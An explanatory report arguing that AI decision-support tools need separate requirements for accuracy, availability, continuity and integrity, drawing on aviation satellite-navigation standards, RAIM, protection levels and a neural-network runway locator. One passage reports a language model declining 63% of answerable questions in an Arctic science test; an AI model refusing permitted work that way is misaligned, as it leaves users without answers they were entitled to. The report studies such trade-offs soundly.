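# Separate requirements for AI decision-support tools: accuracy, availability, continuity, integrity and reliability

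## What one accuracy figure measures and what it leaves out

An AI decision-support tool gives a prediction, warning or recommendation to a person who makes the decision. For example, a doctor reads a risk score and decides whether to order a blood test, or a programmer reads a proposed code change and decides whether to accept it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls the human review in such settings a backstop and credits it with the wide adoption of coding assistants whose reliability is still imperfect. The backstop works only when the person notices that an output is wrong, and people often consult a tool because they cannot easily judge for themselves.

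Developers usually sum up an AI decision-support tool in one number, its accuracy. Aviation authorities, by contrast, set separate requirements for the accuracy, availability, continuity and integrity of an aircraft's navigation system.

### From a test set to a percentage

To measure a tool's accuracy, a developer runs it on a test set, which is a set of cases with known answers that were kept out of the tool's training. Accuracy is the share of outputs that match those answers or, for a tool that outputs a quantity such as a position, how close the outputs come to the true values. The result is an estimate. If the tool gets 950 of 1,000 cases right and the cases are a fair sample, its long-run rate is probably between 93.5% and 96.5%. The estimate is also for particular operating conditions, meaning the inputs, users and surroundings for which somebody has shown the tool's performance,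 so results on sharp photographs are weak evidence of how the tool will perform on blurred ones.

An accuracy percentage can leave out a lot, even about the test set. Suppose a hospital tries a disease-warning tool on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

| | Tool warns | Tool gives no warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
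| Disease absent | 90 (false positives) | 810 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The tool is right about 890 of the 1,000 patients (80 sick and 810 healthy), so its accuracy is 89%. *Interrelationships Among Sensitivity, Precision, Accuracy, Specificity and Predictive Values in Bioassays* defines the other standard measures from the same four counts, each as a share of a different group of patients. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients for whom the tool warns, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients for whom it gives no warning, 810 out of 900, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of warnings that are right, 80 out of 170, or 47%, so a nurse who answers every warning will find a healthy patient more often than a sick one.

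A program that never issued a warning would be right about all 900 healthy patients and score 90%, one percentage point higher than the tool, but its sensitivity would be zero. Accuracy and positive predictive value also depend on how many patients have the disease. If only 10 patients in 1,000 had it, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the tool would catch 8 of them and raise 99 false alarms. Its accuracy would rise to 89.9%, while its positive predictive value would fall to about 7%.

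Most of these tools compute a score and warn when it passes a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more sick patients but raises more false alarms, so each cut-off produces its own table of counts. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots every cut-off on one graph, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and 1 minus specificity on the horizontal. As *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* explains, the area under the curve is 0.5 for a test that carries no information and 1 for a perfect test.

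The area has a plainer reading too. Pair every sick patient with every healthy one, and count the pairs in which the sick patient has the higher score:

area under the ROC curve = pairs in the right order ÷ (number of sick × number of healthy)

A group of 100 sick and 900 healthy patients contains 90,000 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. An area under the ROC curve of 0.85 means that the tool ranks the sick patient above the healthy one in 76,500 of those pairs. This ability to rank one class of case above another is called discrimination. Rabanser and colleagues apply the same count to an AI system's stated confidence, pairing tasks it completed with tasks it failed.

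The area under the curve depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged, even though a patient whose true risk is 60% would now appear on the screen at 30%. Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right, is a separate property. The area also doesn't show which cut-off the hospital has chosen, although nurses work with only one cut-off at a time.

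All these measures count or rank outputs the tool gave. A developer can report all of them without recording how often the tool gave no output, whether it stopped partway through a job, or whether anything on the screen marked the wrong outputs as doubtful. The measures also leave out the kind of error. Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate, or a harmless formatting slip from a deleted file.

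### Five properties and their names

Engineers have terms for most of what an accuracy figure leaves out. *Quantifying the performance of navigation systems and standards for assisted-GNSS*, a column in the satellite navigation trade magazine Inside GNSS, notes that the terms accuracy, integrity, continuity and availability are older than satellite navigation and have broader meanings across engineering. They apply with little adjustment to decision-support tools, such as one that shows nurses on a hospital ward each patient's risk of getting worse overnight.

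Accuracy is how often, or how closely, the outputs a tool gives match the truth. If a tool sorted 1,000 patients into high and low risk last month and outcomes matched its classification for 890 of them, its accuracy was 89%.

Availability is how often the tool gives a usable output when it is needed. If the nurses open it 200 times and get a usable score 190 times, availability is 95%. EUSPA's *What is GNSS*, an introduction from the European Union's space agency, counts a navigation signal as available only while it also meets the criteria for accuracy, integrity and continuity. On that strict reading, a score that appears on the screen but fails one of the other criteria does not count as usable.

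Continuity is the probability that a tool working at the start of a task keeps working until the task ends. If the ward tool is working at the start of 100 night shifts and runs without a break through 98 of them, the estimate is 98%. High availability does not guarantee continuity. A tool that drops out for ten seconds every hour is available more than 99.7% of the time, but it is interrupted during every shift.

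Integrity is the trust that can be placed in an output, and it includes timely warning when the tool should not be used. If the feed of laboratory results fails, a ward tool with good integrity promptly replaces its score with a notice telling nurses not to use the tool. Navipedia's *GNSS Performances* (2011), an entry in the European Space Agency's encyclopedia of satellite navigation, treats integrity separately from accuracy because a large error can occur without warning while the system still meets its accuracy specification. Similarly, *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) explains that a small average error does not by itself satisfy an integrity requirement, because the requirement concerns the occasions when the error is dangerous and the user keeps relying on the output.

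An integrity requirement limits the integrity risk, which is the probability that an output's error exceeds the alert limit and the user is not warned in time. The alert limit is the largest error tolerable for a given use, and the time-to-alert is the longest permitted delay between an intolerable error and an effective warning. For a tool that answers yes or no, any wrong answer exceeds the alert limit.

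In engineering, reliability means delivering correct service throughout a stated period. For example, a ward tool might have a 90% chance of running for 30 days without a failure. Continuity is similar, but the period it covers is the length of the task.

Computer scientists independently developed a similar list. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". As a practical test, it also defines a dependable system as one that avoids failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. It divides dependability into availability (readiness for correct service), reliability (continuity of correct service), safety (absence of catastrophic consequences), integrity (absence of improper alterations to the system) and maintainability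 (ability to undergo modifications and repairs). Security combines availability and integrity with confidentiality. The paper also distinguishes signalled failures, which the system detects and announces, from unsignalled ones, and calls a warning without a failure a false alarm.

Avižienis and colleagues hold that a specification must state the acceptable frequency and severity of failures for each attribute the application needs, given named classes of faults and a particular environment of use. They note that an application may not need every attribute and that some attributes conflict, as availability and safety can when the safe action is to shut the system down. Strict requirements also have drawbacks. Their example is the Advanced Automation System, a failed project to replace the ageing computers of American air traffic control. Its requirements initially allowed three seconds of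 complete outage per year, and a new contract in 1994 relaxed the limit to five minutes.

Integrity and reliability mean different things in different fields, and a reader who misses the difference will misread a specification. In computer security, integrity means that nobody has altered data or a system without authority. A risk score that reaches the nurse exactly as the software computed it has integrity in this sense, even if the score is wrong. The rest of this report uses integrity in its navigation sense. Reliability can have an even broader meaning. Rabanser and colleagues use it for AI agents to cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

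The definition of accuracy also varies. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), a study of language models that can abstain, or decline to answer, counts an output as accurate if it is a correct answer or a correct abstention. In one of its tests, abstaining was the correct response to all 100 questions, so a program that always abstained would have scored 100%.

### Two tools with the same score

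For example, two tools might each receive 1,000 requests and answer 950 correctly. Tool A answers the other 50 wrongly, without warning. Tool B declines 40, notifying the user each time, and answers 10 wrongly without warning.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 950 | 950 |
| Wrong answers without warning | 50 | 10 |
| Requests declined, with notice | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy, counting all requests | 95% | 95% |
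| Accuracy, counting only answers given | 95% | 99% |
| Availability | 100% | 96% |

Counted per request, both tools are 95% accurate. Counted per answer, B is right 950 times out of 960, which is 99%. A user of A meets five times as many unwarned errors, and a user of B has to manage without the tool on one request in 25. (The availability figures treat every answer that arrives without a warning as usable, because the user has no ground for setting it aside.)

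This fuller table still leaves out continuity, which depends on when the refusals occur. Suppose the 1,000 requests make up 100 tasks of ten requests each, and B always answers the first request of a task. If its 40 refusals all occur in five tasks, the other 95 run without interruption, but only 60 do if the refusals are spread over 40 tasks.

Two models with the same accuracy can give false responses at very different rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what language models know about people, places and other entities, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave correct responses 38.80% of the time. Llama gave false responses 30.00% of the time and Gemma 58.67%, because Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma under 3%, by subtraction.

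A tool can also decline too often, though. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test on Arctic science in which some questions have no right option, OpenAI's ChatGPT Astra was right in 54.0% of the answers it gave, against 26.1% to 37.9% for the seven other models. It also declined 63.0% of the questions that had a right option. A researcher who needed answers would want to know both numbers. The comparison is descriptive and does not establish that the differences are statistically significant.

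The two-tool example also favours B, which gives as many right answers as A despite its refusals. In practice, a tool that refuses usually loses some right answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) examined language models that learned to decline problems because their developers penalised wrong answers in training. On the problems that one of these models declined, a model trained without the penalty was right 33.6% of the time, compared with 88.5% over the whole set, so the refusals were mostly on hard problems. A much heavier penalty made a model decline about a third of a set of mathematics problems, and the unpenalised model solved 75.2% of the ones it declined.

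If the 33.6% applied to Tool B and its developer removed the option to decline, about 13 of the 40 refusals would become right answers and 27 would become wrong ones. Accuracy per request would rise from 95% to 96.3%, and unwarned errors would rise from 10 to 37. A developer whose only target was accuracy per request would make that change and report an improvement. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) cites a general argument that optimising ordinary accuracy can encourage language models to guess.

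A different scoring rule would reverse the incentive. If a right answer scores one point, a refusal zero and an unwarned error minus one, A scores 900, B scores 940, and B without its refusals scores 926. The example therefore shows that ordinary accuracy is a poor summary, but not that a tool needs four or five separate limits. The cases are needed to determine whether differences like those between A and B call for separate requirements, each with its own threshold, or only for a better score.

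## Satellite navigation for landing aircraft: four requirements, each with its own limit

An aircraft can work out its position from the radio signals of a global navigation satellite system (GNSS), such as the American Global Positioning System (GPS). SLCAA's *Part 10A Aeronautical Telecommunications Radio Navigational Aids* (2024), in which Sierra Leone's civil aviation authority restates the international rules, limits the horizontal error of GPS to 9 m for 95% of the time. That limit is a global average and excludes errors added by the atmosphere and the receiver. An aircraft en route between airports needs to know its position only to within 3.7 km, about 400 times the GPS limit, so GPS would qualify if accuracy were the only requirement.

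Aviation authorities wanted more than accuracy. Older ground-based radio beacons monitor their own signals and typically shut down when they detect a significant error. Under Sierra Leone's rules, for example, if the error of a precision distance-measuring beacon exceeds its limit for more than one second, a monitor must stop the transmission and warn a control point. The same must happen if the monitor itself fails. SatSleuth's *Primary Civil Aviation Concerns with GPS*, from an early guide to the system, notes that nobody had proved the fault monitoring and response time of GPS sufficient for civil aviation. The US National Academies, writing before 1997, also judged that GPS alone lacked the availability and continuity to be an aircraft's primary means of navigation.

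GPS has its own integrity limit. The probability that the error in the distance to a satellite exceeds a set bound, with no alert within 10 seconds, must be at most 1 in 100,000 per hour. For en-route flight, the limit is 1 in 10 million per hour, though it concerns the aircraft's position rather than the distance to a satellite. Extra checks on the aircraft or on the ground still have to make up most of the hundredfold difference.

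### The limits for two phases of flight

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, sets the requirements in Annex 10 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. They cover the "signal in space", which is what the satellites and their supporting ground stations deliver to a fault-free receiver. The table below takes two operations from ICAO's *Proposals for the Amendment of Annex 10, Volume I, Concerning GNSS* (2013) and adds the alert limits from SLCAA, which gives the same values for the other figures. A Category I precision approach is a landing approach with vertical guidance down to a height of about 60 m, where the pilot must see the runway or climb away.

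| Requirement | En route | Category I precision approach |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal accuracy (95%) | 3.7 km | 16 m |
| Vertical accuracy (95%) | none | 6 m to 4 m |
| Horizontal alert limit | 7.4 km (oceanic) or 3.7 km (continental) | 40 m |
| Vertical alert limit | none | 35 m to 10 m |
| Integrity | 1 − 1×10⁻⁷ per hour | 1 − 2×10⁻⁷ in any approach |
| Time-to-alert | 5 minutes | 6 seconds |
| Continuity | 1 − 1×10⁻⁴ to 1 − 1×10⁻⁸ per hour | 1 − 8×10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds |
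| Availability | 0.99 to 0.99999 | 0.99 to 0.99999 |

On a Category I approach, the integrity requirement allows an unwarned error beyond the alert limit at most once in 5 million approaches. The continuity requirement allows a loss of service 8 times in a million during any 15 seconds. *The SBAS Integrity Concept Standardised by ICAO* (Roturier, Chatre and Ventura-Traveset, 2006) takes an approach to last 150 seconds, or ten such periods, so the allowed chance of losing guidance partway through is about 1 in 12,500. The rules therefore allow an interrupted approach about 400 times as often as an unwarned dangerous error. A crew can climb away and try again after losing guidance, but has no reason to do so if the guidance is wrong and there is no warning.

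Availability of 99% permits a total of 3.7 days a year without service, and 99.999% permits about five minutes. The ranges in the table are deliberately wide. According to ICAO, the en-route continuity figure depends on traffic density, airspace complexity and whether aircraft have other navigation aids as backup. Approaches may go ahead even where the system does not meet the continuity requirement, if the authority has considered suitable mitigation. CAAP's *Amendment to CAR ANS Part 6* (2023), from the civil aviation authority of the Philippines, permits a Category I vertical alert limit above 10 m only after a safety analysis of the specific system. Because the limits are separate, a regulator can relax one for a stated reason without changing the others.

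### Rare errors and the 95% figure

Accuracy and integrity concern different parts of the same distribution of errors, and the two can be only loosely connected. Civil aviation usually measures accuracy at the 95th percentile, while integrity requirements refer to percentiles between 99.999% and 99.9999999%, according to Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011).

Suppose that a system just meets the strictest accuracy requirement in the table, a vertical error within 4 m for 95% of the time, and that its errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is then 2.04 m. An error of 10 m is 4.9 standard deviations from zero, and the chance of an error at least that large is about one in a million.

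Suppose the spread triples to 6.1 m for 0.1% of the time, or about a minute and a half a day. During those periods, the error exceeds 10 m about 10% of the time. Overall, it exceeds 10 m about 0.01% of the time, a hundred times as often as before. The 95% figure rises from 4 m to 4.01 m, a difference no ordinary accuracy test would detect.

Even with perfectly Gaussian errors, a system that meets the strictest accuracy requirement can still need a monitor when the alert limit is 10 m. If each approach counts as one draw from the error distribution, the error exceeds the alert limit on one approach in a million, which is five times the integrity risk that ICAO allows. Better accuracy would help, but it is an inefficient way to deal with the bad spells. If their spread stayed three times the normal one, the designer would have to cut the everyday 95% error from 4 m to about 1.75 m to bring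 the risk below ICAO's limit. The alternative is to detect the bad spells and warn the pilot.

### How a receiver bounds an error it cannot see

Nobody can observe the true error in flight, because it is the difference between the computed position and the true one, which is unknown. Instead, the receiver computes a protection level, a bound that the true error may exceed only with a small probability derived from the integrity requirement. *Protection Level*, a page from EGNOS, the European service that broadcasts corrections to GPS, describes the horizontal protection level as the radius of a circle around the true position that should contain the indicated position. It describes the vertical protection level as half the length of a vertical line, centred on the true position, that should contain the indicated height.

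A receiver can get the information for such a bound from spare satellites. It must solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the offset of its cheap clock, so it needs distances to at least four satellites, as *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2025) explains. With a fifth it can check whether the distances agree, and with a sixth it can also work out which satellite is at fault. Engineers call this method receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM).

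Navipedia's *RAIM Fundamentals* (2011) sets out the procedure. The receiver computes a position from all the distances and measures how badly each distance fits that position. It combines the mismatches into a single test figure, usually their root mean square, and compares that figure with a threshold. If the figure is too high, the receiver excludes the distance most likely to be faulty and computes the position again. It repeats the test until the remaining distances agree or it has too few satellites to continue.

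Agreement doesn't prove that every remaining signal is good. An error of 1 m in the distance to one satellite might move the position by 2 m, while the same error in another might move it by half a metre, depending on where the satellites are in the sky. The dangerous satellite is the one whose fault would move the position furthest for a given rise in the test figure. Classic RAIM assumes that this satellite is the faulty one and that it has only just escaped detection:

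protection level = worst ratio × (threshold + allowance for missed faults) + allowance for ordinary errors

The worst ratio is the largest position error per unit of the test figure for any satellite. In an invented example with a ratio of 3 and a threshold of 5 m, an undetected fault could move the position by 15 m. A bound of 15 m would be too low, however, because a fault right at the threshold goes undetected half the time, as ordinary errors in the other signals can push the test figure either way. Adding an allowance of 4 m to the threshold and another of 6 m to the position error gives a protection level of 3 × (5 + 4) + 6 = 33 m.

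Landing approaches with vertical guidance need a tighter bound, which an augmentation system can supply. EGNOS is one, and its American counterpart is the Wide Area Augmentation System. Reference stations on the ground, at known positions, measure the errors in the satellite signals. The system then broadcasts corrections, together with a standard deviation for the error that remains after correction. Roturier and colleagues give the vertical protection level as:

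vertical protection level = K × √(S₁²σ₁² + S₂²σ₂² + … + S_N²σ_N²)

Here σ₁ is the standard deviation of the remaining error in the distance to satellite 1, and S₁ is how strongly that error affects the computed height. The square root is the standard deviation of the height error. Multiplying it by K gives a bound that the height error exceeds only with the required probability. For these approaches K is 5.33, because a Gaussian error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations in either direction about once in 10 million.

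The system in the earlier example had a vertical standard deviation of 2.04 m, so its protection level would be 10.9 m. The receiver would declare the service available for an approach with a 35 m alert limit but unavailable for one with a 10 m limit, even though the actual error at that moment is probably under 2 m. The receiver repeats the comparison at every update and withdraws the service whenever the protection level is above the alert limit, because the risk may then be too high.

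Yan and colleagues put these parts together in a formula for the integrity risk of a whole operation:

integrity risk = P(service declared available, and error > alert limit, and no effective warning within the time-to-alert) ≤ allowed risk

A large error doesn't count towards integrity risk if the user is warned promptly or the service is already unavailable. Navipedia notes that the civil aviation standards do not define integrity risk explicitly, and its own basic definition leaves out the time-to-alert. ICAO's requirement for the designers of augmentation systems is somewhat stricter, since it counts an error as out of tolerance once the error passes the protection level, even if it has not reached the alert limit.

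Protection levels also cannot cover every fault in the ground equipment. According to Roturier and colleagues, the ground system must detect its own faults, and the share it may miss is the allowed risk divided by the probability of a fault. If equipment failed in one approach out of 10,000 and the allowed risk were one in 10 million, the system could miss at most one fault in 1,000. EGNOS uses two processing chains, fed by reference stations from different manufacturers, so that one chain can check the other. Its safety devices act automatically because a human operator could not respond within the time-to-alert.

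### The Stanford diagram

Engineers check protection levels afterwards with the Stanford diagram. Each point represents one moment of operation, with the actual error on the horizontal axis and the protection level on the vertical axis. The data come from receivers at surveyed sites, where the actual error can be determined. The diagonal marks where error and protection level are equal, and two other lines mark the alert limit, one on each axis.

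With an alert limit of 35 m, the diagram sorts outcomes as follows.

| Protection level | Actual error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 11 m | 3 m | Safe use |
| 40 m | 3 m | Unavailable (the receiver withdraws a position that was in fact good) |
| 11 m | 15 m | Misleading information: the error exceeds its bound but is still tolerable |
| 11 m | 40 m | Hazardously misleading information |

An accuracy figure would be the same for the moments in the top two rows, since the error is 3 m in both, but the pilot can use the position in only one of them. The diagram also shows near misses, which are points just above the diagonal, where the error almost reached its bound. Many such points are a reason for concern even if none has crossed the diagonal.

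A diagram that shows no integrity failures can still be falsely reassuring. Tossaint, Samson and colleagues (2006), in *The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram*, point out that the diagram normally uses every satellite in view, so the others can mask a satellite whose error exceeds its stated bound. An aircraft that has lost track of some satellites doesn't get that protection. They therefore recomputed the position and protection level each second for every possible combination of four or more satellites, more than 17 million combinations for one day's data.

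The new diagram, which includes all the combinations, reversed the ranking of two systems. On the ordinary diagram, a test version of EGNOS never meant for safety-critical use had looked better than the real service, with availability of 99.99%. For one bad day in the Canary Islands, the ordinary diagram showed no misleading information from the test version, while the new one showed a huge number of cases. The real service kept every error within its bound across a wide network of European sites for more than three months. That is good evidence for those sites and months, but far too little data to confirm a rate of one in 5 million by counting.

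### What a stricter monitor costs

A designer can always reduce integrity risk by withdrawing the service more readily. A receiver that always displayed a warning would have no integrity risk, but it would also have no availability. An integrity limit therefore needs availability and continuity limits beside it. For the same reason, Roturier and colleagues recall, experts on ICAO's satellite navigation panel argued at length over how to protect users without sacrificing availability.

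Suppose a monitor tests one quantity every 15 seconds. When nothing is wrong, the quantity varies around zero with a standard deviation of one unit, and a certain fault shifts it by seven units.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms per test | Share of these faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 units | 6.8 in a million | 0.62% |
| 4 units | 63 in a million | 0.13% |

The 4-unit threshold misses about a fifth as many faults as the 4.5-unit threshold, but it raises nine times as many false alarms. If every false alarm interrupts the approach, the 4.5-unit threshold stays just within the continuity allowance of 8 interruptions in a million per 15 seconds, while the 4-unit threshold causes nearly eight times as many as allowed.

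Caution about the error model also reduces availability. A designer who doubts the broadcast standard deviations might double them, which would raise the protection level in the earlier example from 10.9 m to 21.8 m. The system could then no longer support an approach with a 20 m alert limit, although its positions would be as accurate as before. Yan and colleagues note that conservative Gaussian bounds on errors with many extreme values can have the same effect. More satellites or better corrections can improve both integrity and availability, but with a given set of signals the designer has to trade one for the other.

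### A clock fault in 2004 and an outage in 2019

Two well-known failures show what the different limits are for. On 1 January 2004, the atomic clock on GPS satellite SVN 23 failed. Receivers convert signal travel time into distance, so the clock error became a distance error. The satellite kept transmitting as though it were healthy for about three hours before its operators marked it unhealthy, and by then the distance error had grown to hundreds of kilometres. A receiver with RAIM and enough other satellites in view could detect and exclude the bad signal, but one without such a check had no warning.

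In July 2019 the European system, Galileo, lost its navigation service for about six days. Equipment in the ground control centres had malfunctioned, so the system could not produce fresh predictions of the satellites' orbits and clocks. The operators first warned of degraded service and then told users not to use the signals. Most receivers that used Galileo also used GPS, so they kept working with GPS alone.

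The Galileo failure caused far more lost time than the 2004 GPS clock fault. It lasted six days, or 1.6% of a year, which alone would reduce a full year's availability to 98.4%, below the lowest figure in ICAO's table. The clock fault lasted three hours, or 0.03% of a year, and affected only one satellite. But it was more dangerous for a user who relied on the output, because the signal was wrong and carried no warning. The alert took about a thousand times as long as the 10 seconds that the present GPS standard allows.

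The international standard for GPS once allowed up to three such events, called "major service failures", a year across all the satellites. ICAO proposed deleting that text in its 2012 letter to member states, and its replacement is the hourly limit on unwarned errors. Unlike the yearly count, the new limit includes how long a warning may take.

### What an integrity claim assumes

No operator can fly enough approaches to measure a risk of one in 5 million directly, so an integrity claim has to come from a model. Yan and colleagues list four kinds of assumption behind such a claim: the models of ordinary errors, how errors depend on each other, which faults are possible and how probable each fault is. They distinguish integrity from credibility. A stated uncertainty or risk is credible if the evidence and modelling behind it justify it, so a protection level calculated correctly from its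 formula may still not be credible.

A wrong error model can raise the risk above the permitted level even when the receiver's arithmetic is correct. In the earlier example, suppose that the alert limit is 12 m, which is within ICAO's range for Category I, and that the broadcast standard deviation leaves out the daily minute and a half when the spread triples. The receiver computes a protection level of 10.9 m throughout and shows the service as available. During that minute and a half, the error exceeds 12 m about 5% of the time. Over all approaches, the risk is 5 in 100,000, which is 250 times the permitted level.

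The Gaussian assumption caused difficulty for ICAO's panel. Roturier and colleagues report that real errors may have a non-zero average or more extreme values than a Gaussian curve predicts, and that designers may lack the data to tell. The aviation community first hoped to put a wider Gaussian curve around each source of error and add the curves up. Further study showed that this was certain to work if each distribution was symmetric with a single peak, which the panel could not guarantee for every system. In June 2000 the panel left each system's designer to find a valid method and show that the result met the overall limit. Satellite operators now make similar commitments. Inside GNSS's *What commitments have the various constellation providers made to GNSS users* describes one in which the operator states a standard deviation large enough for a Gaussian curve to bound the actual errors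 in its signals.

Dependence between errors can be just as damaging. Two independent sources of vertical error, each with a standard deviation of 3 m, combine to 4.2 m and give a protection level of 22.6 m. If both have the same cause and always rise together, they combine to 6 m, and the protection level should be 32 m. The factor of 5.33 also rests on the assumption that errors stay correlated for about 360 seconds, so a 150-second approach has only one independent chance of a bad error. If the errors changed independently every 15 seconds, there would be ten chances, and the risk could be almost ten times as high.

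The fault list can be incomplete. Classic RAIM, for example, allows for only one faulty satellite at a time. Two satellites with matching errors might produce measurements consistent enough to pass the test, and the protection level would not account for those errors. Engineers have extended the method to several simultaneous faults, but someone still has to decide how many to allow for.

Estimates of fault probability come from past records and depend on what counts as a fault. Alonso Alonso, in *Galileo Broadcast Ephemeris and Clock Errors and Observed Fault Probabilities for ARAIM*, found two Galileo satellite faults in a five-year period. A different error threshold, 25.04 m, added two more, one of which lasted over six hours. The fault rate stayed within the operator's commitment under either threshold, but with so few events, the choice of threshold strongly affects the estimate.

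Accuracy at a given moment is weak evidence of whether these assumptions hold. Yan and colleagues describe a hypothetical scenario in which the positioning error grows, but the system widens its stated uncertainty to match and then withdraws the service in time. Accuracy is poor, yet the uncertainty report is credible and the user is safe. In another scenario, the error happens to be small, but the system fails to account for a dependence between its sensors and states too narrow an uncertainty. Independent tests could show that this report is unsound before anything goes wrong. They also consider an error that passes the alert limit without a timely warning. Such an event should be investigated, but it doesn't prove by itself that the risk is above its own limit of one in 5 million, which still allows an occasional failure.

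## A neural network that locates the runway: integrity monitoring applied to a learned model

A runway looks different from every point on an approach, so a camera image of it contains information about where the aircraft is. In the systems described here, a neural network (a program that learns a task from labelled examples) finds the runway's four corners in the image. The corners' real coordinates are known, so the system can use geometry to calculate the camera's position and orientation from where the corners appear in the image. The method needs no satellite signal or radio beacon, so it is a candidate backup for GPS during landing.

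A neural network that locates the runway guides the aircraft without a person first weighing its output, so it is not a decision-support tool. It is still informative because researchers at Stanford University, with funding from Airbus, have applied RAIM's consistency test and the protection level to such a model. Comparing it with GPS shows which parts of the method carry over and which assumptions are no longer supported.

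### Uncertainty for each corner

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, used LARD, a public set of images labelled with the runway's four corners. They trained on 10,093 images and validated on 1,261. For each corner, their networks score every cell of a coarse grid laid over the image, turn the scores into probabilities and average the cells' positions, weighted by those probabilities, so the estimated position can fall between two pixels. The average error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on the network, compared with 1.5 to 10.6 pixels for the same networks with a conventional final layer.

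The network also outputs a standard deviation for each coordinate of each corner. Nobody can label an image with the right standard deviation, so the training has to produce it indirectly, through the penalty that the network learns to minimise. For one coordinate, the standard form of this penalty is:

penalty = ½ × (error ÷ σ)² + ln σ

Here σ is the standard deviation that the network outputs. If the error is 3 pixels, the penalty is 4.5 for a σ of 1, 1.6 for a σ of 3 and 2.3 for a σ of 10. Both overconfidence and excessive caution therefore increase the penalty, and over many images the network minimizes it by matching σ to the typical error for each kind of image.

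Valentin and colleagues checked the network's stated ranges for calibration and sharpness. Ranges are well calibrated if, for example, those meant to contain the true coordinate 90% of the time do so for 90% of coordinates. On the validation images, the ranges were well calibrated but slightly overconfident, and the researchers estimate that raising every standard deviation by about 20% would correct this. Sharpness means how narrow the ranges are. It matters because a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The network's typical standard deviation was about one pixel, so its ranges were also narrow.

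In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, a paper led by Airbus researchers, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) added calibrated uncertainties to an already trained network without changing its predictions. They carried the uncertainties through to the aircraft's position and compared examples from San Francisco and Atlanta with positions from differential GPS, a more precise form of GPS. Their design uses a filter that combines the camera-based position estimate with data from other sensors and gives less weight to the more uncertain ones, so an overconfident network's errors would have too much influence on the aircraft's estimated position.

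But good calibration is not enough to provide a protection level. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Context-conditioned Gaussian Overbounds for Convolution-Based Uncertainty Propagation*, point out that the usual methods are designed for good average performance and do not guarantee that extreme errors stay within the stated range. Even conformal prediction, which sets the width of a model's ranges from its errors on held-out cases, normally guarantees only the overall success rate. If one image in ten is hazy, ranges that are right 99% of the time overall could be right for every clear image but only 90% of the hazy ones.

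### A consistency test for the corners

A network can also predict low uncertainty when it is badly wrong, on images unlike those it was trained on. Valentin and colleagues therefore don't rely on the predicted uncertainty alone, and also check each image with a test modeled on RAIM. The test finds the position and orientation that best fit the four predicted corners, then measures how far each predicted corner lies from where the real corner would appear from that position and orientation. It divides each distance by the network's predicted standard deviation, adds up the squares of the results and rejects the image if the total is above a threshold.

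The four corners supply eight measurements, one horizontal and one vertical for each. There are six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation, so two measurements are spare. If the errors follow the stated distributions, the total exceeds 23 about once in 100,000 images, so a designer who can accept that rate of false alarms would set the threshold at 23.

In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. The four corners then outlined a runway shorter than the real one, and no viewpoint makes a runway of the known length and width look like that. Valentin and colleagues imposed the same mistake on all their validation images and found the totals clearly separated from the normal ones. This is good evidence that the test can catch one large, artificial fault. Smaller displacements leave smaller mismatches, and the experiment did not establish how small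 a fault the test can catch.

The test depends heavily on calibration. If the true errors were 20% larger than stated, as the validation results suggest, the totals would be 44% larger and false alarms would rise from one in 100,000 images to about one in 3,000. If the uncertainty is overstated, false alarms fall but the test misses more faults. Valentin and colleagues consider slight underconfidence the safer mistake. It is safer for a bound on the position error, which widens with the stated uncertainty, but not for the test, which becomes less sensitive.

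The images also limit what the results can show. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), which extends the data set, reports that the original synthetic images came from Google Earth, which cannot simulate clouds and has little support for night scenes. The original data set also included some unrealistic approaches and covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial traffic. A complete system also needs an earlier stage that finds the runway in the full image. Valentin and colleagues instead cropped each image around the runway, so their results assume that this stage works.

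### A protection level for the camera's position

Corners that pass the test can still be wrong. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, therefore calculate how far an undetected fault could move the estimate, separately for each of the three position coordinates and three angles:

protection level = worst ratio × largest mismatch allowed for + K × standard deviation of ordinary error

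The worst ratio has the same meaning as in RAIM, and the other terms come from a risk budget. Bruvik and colleagues allow a total risk of 10 in a million, split equally between ordinary errors and faults. The 5 in a million for ordinary errors makes K about 4.6. For faults, they assume each corner has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty, so about 4 images in 10,000 contain a faulty corner. The test may therefore miss 1 in 80 faults at the edge of the bound, which is 5 in a million divided by 4 in 10,000. With a threshold of 23, that means allowing for a mismatch of about seven standard deviations.

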